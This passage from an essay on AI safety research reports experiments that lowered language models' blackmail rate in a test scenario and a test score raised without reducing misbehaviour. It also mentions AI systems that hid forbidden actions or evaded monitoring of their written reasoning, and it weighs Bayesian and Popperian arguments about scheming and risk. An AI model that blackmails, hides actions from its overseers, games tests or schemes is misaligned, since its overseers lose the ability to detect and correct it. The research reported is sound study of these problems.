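The small effect of the plain refusals is surprising, since every example came from a scenario very like the test. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only advises them, yet 3 million tokens of these examples had as much effect as 85 million tokens of practice on near-copies of the test. The quality of the advice answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

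In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Such improvements persisted through later RL training.

Another drawback of training on near-copies of the test was that it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so the developers could no longer use the test to detect the misbehaviour that remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

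Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. They call the model's expectations about how AIs behave its "prior", but they never compute a posterior, and their measurements would mean the same without the term.

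The results fit the persona account, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. A refusal with good reasons is better evidence of good character than a bare refusal. In one variant, the researchers preceded well-behaved answers with an instruction to stop at nothing, and this lowered the misalignment rate by more. This fits too, because behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character. Someone who rejects the persona account can still use the training method.

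Experiments can show that a change works without showing why. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried to remove unwanted traits from Google's Gemini by filtering its fine-tuning data. The filtering often worked surprisingly badly. For blackmail and for confusion about the date, they found small sets of prompts for which substituting another model's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know what in the remaining data carries the traits.

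A clean test result is also limited evidence of safety. If 3,000 independent trials produce no blackmail, an analyst can say with 95% confidence, without a prior, that the rate is below about 0.1%, but only for trials of that kind. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

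Looking inside the model might catch what such tests miss. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, but they now give more weight to safety problems where their research could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

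One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the advice experiment looks more like a promising exception than the normal result.

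### Critics who reject forecasts of knowledge

Analysts often reason about AI risk in explicitly Bayesian terms, and some critics think the case for worrying fails if this approach is wrong. These critics draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who developed Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. On this view, people don't extract theories from data, and Einstein didn't find general relativity by updating on examples.

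The critics draw three conclusions about AI. The first is that language models only recombine what is in their training data, so making them bigger won't produce a mind that creates explanations. The second is that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. Brett Hall, a follower of Deutsch, used this argument against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superintelligence. The third is that a machine that could create explanations would be a person. They think it would understand morality better than we do, just as it would understand physics better, and would deserve cooperation instead of confinement.

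The claim about language models is the easiest to test. AI systems now prove new theorems, and even LeCun, who thinks they lack a reliable understanding of the physical world, accepts that they can prove theorems. The critics can reply that a proof isn't an explanatory theory, but then they need to say what would count as such a theory before a machine produces one, as Popper would have insisted. Defenders of the risk arguments add that engineers built machines that use language without first understanding how people use it, so a philosophical breakthrough may not be necessary.

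Popper's argument shows that we can't predict the content of future discoveries, but we can still predict some things that depend on them. In 2001 someone could have predicted that reading a human genome would become much cheaper without knowing how the new machines would work. Similarly, researchers can use scaling laws to predict a larger model's loss without knowing what the model will learn. Popper's argument also applies to the critics' own forecasts, because if nobody can predict what future knowledge will bring, nobody can be confident that superintelligence will be kind.

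Skilled forecasters have a good record on short-range questions. A team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. Their best participants, whom they called superforecasters, stayed ahead from one year to the next. Most of the questions concerned the next year or so. Tetlock's earlier research had found little skill in experts' political forecasts over several years.

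Forecasters have a worse record on AI. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One question can't prove that anyone is badly calibrated, but both groups underestimated the progress that forecasts of AI risk depend on. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave a 3% chance.

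The critics have good grounds to distrust exact long-range probabilities. Ngo's complaint that Bayesians neglect the invention of theories comes partly from the same tradition, yet he takes AI risk seriously. Much of the concern about AI risk also doesn't depend on such probabilities. A Popperian could start from the conjecture that RL makes a model want to help its users and look for a severe test. The experiment on o3 was a test of that kind. The late version kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader wanted, which counted against the conjecture.

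The moral argument is separate from epistemology. A clever fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Whether a machine that understands morality also cares about it depends on what its training rewarded, which is the question safety researchers started with.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

A less drastic response is to keep probabilities but not require a single number. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for this in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). When evidence is thin and conflicting, there may be no reason to favour a probability of 1% over 3%, and choosing 2% because it lies between them is arbitrary. DiGiovanni would use a set of probability distributions, which philosophers call imprecise credences. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution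 in the set.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster somewhere between 0.4% and 3%, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The expected saving is between $20 billion and $150 billion. Whichever figure in the range is right, the measure is worth buying at $10 billion and not at $200 billion. At $50 billion, the range doesn't determine whether it is worth buying. With a single estimate of 2%, the expected saving would have been $100 billion, and the analyst would have confidently concluded that the measure was worth $50 billion.

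Ranges widen quickly when an estimate multiplies several uncertain steps. If an argument for catastrophe has three premises, each with a probability between 20% and 80% given the ones before, the conclusion has a probability between 0.8% and 51%. Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming might become a similarly wide range if each of his judgements were replaced by a range.

The consequences are worse when nobody knows whether a measure helps. A strict safety law might halve the risk, or it might drive research to less careful developers and raise the risk by a tenth. If the analyst can't assign probabilities to these outcomes, even a law that costs nothing may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. DiGiovanni thinks attempts to improve the very distant future usually face this difficulty. Infra-Bayesianism also uses sets of distributions, but it always gives an answer because the agent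 picks the option with the highest expected value in its worst case.

The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. Suppose someone's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so the person may decline both, even though taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains. The usual reply is that a person who considers the two bets together will take both, which works if they know both bets are coming.

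The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, and an analyst who lowers the bottom of the range from 0.4% to 0.1% changes which measures pass. Still, it seems better to learn that a $50 billion decision depends on a disputed figure than to hide the dispute in an average. More evidence can narrow the range, and cheap precautions can be taken in the meantime.

### What each safety argument needs

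Some safety arguments lose their conclusions without Bayesian premises, while others lose only a number or an explanation.

| Argument | Bayesian premise | If the premise fails | Evidence that could stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting arguments for scheming | Training draws models from a prior | Scheming is still possible, but the count gives no probability | Measurements of training pressures, as in Apollo Research's framework |
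| Simplicity and speed arguments | The prior favours short or fast algorithms | No verdict on schemers either way | Experiments that make extra reasoning costly |
| Malign Solomonoff prior | The predictor weights programs by length | No reason to expect it in trained networks | Checks for forecasts that go wrong when the stakes rise |
| Oracle that thinks it is simulated | The oracle forecasts from its credence in being simulated | The problem doesn't arise | Its forecasts on the assumption that it isn't simulated |
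| Deference in the off-switch game | The machine's prior includes what people want | It may bypass people | Shutdown controls that engineers verify separately |
| Failure of KL penalties in new situations | The imitator keeps strange hypotheses that fit its data | The size of the danger is unknown | The probabilities that real models give to strange actions |
| Pessimistic harm check | The true hypothesis has enough prior probability | The guarantee lapses | Miss rates against red teams |
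| Scientist AI | The predictor gets close to a posterior that recognises harm | Its accuracy and harm check lose their justification | Trials of a trained predictor, and searches for dangerous ones with similar loss |
| Uncertainty as a warning of unfamiliar inputs | Plausible weight settings disagree about such inputs | Agreement is no sign of safety | Tests on data from new sources |
| Inoculation prompting | Fine-tuning examples are evidence about a character | The method still works, but needs another explanation | Training experiments like those of Kutasov and colleagues |
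| Reward-seeking after RL | None | Nothing changes | The experiments on o3, repeated on other models |
| Numerical estimates of catastrophe | The evidence supports one exact probability | A range replaces the number | Forecasting records on similar questions |
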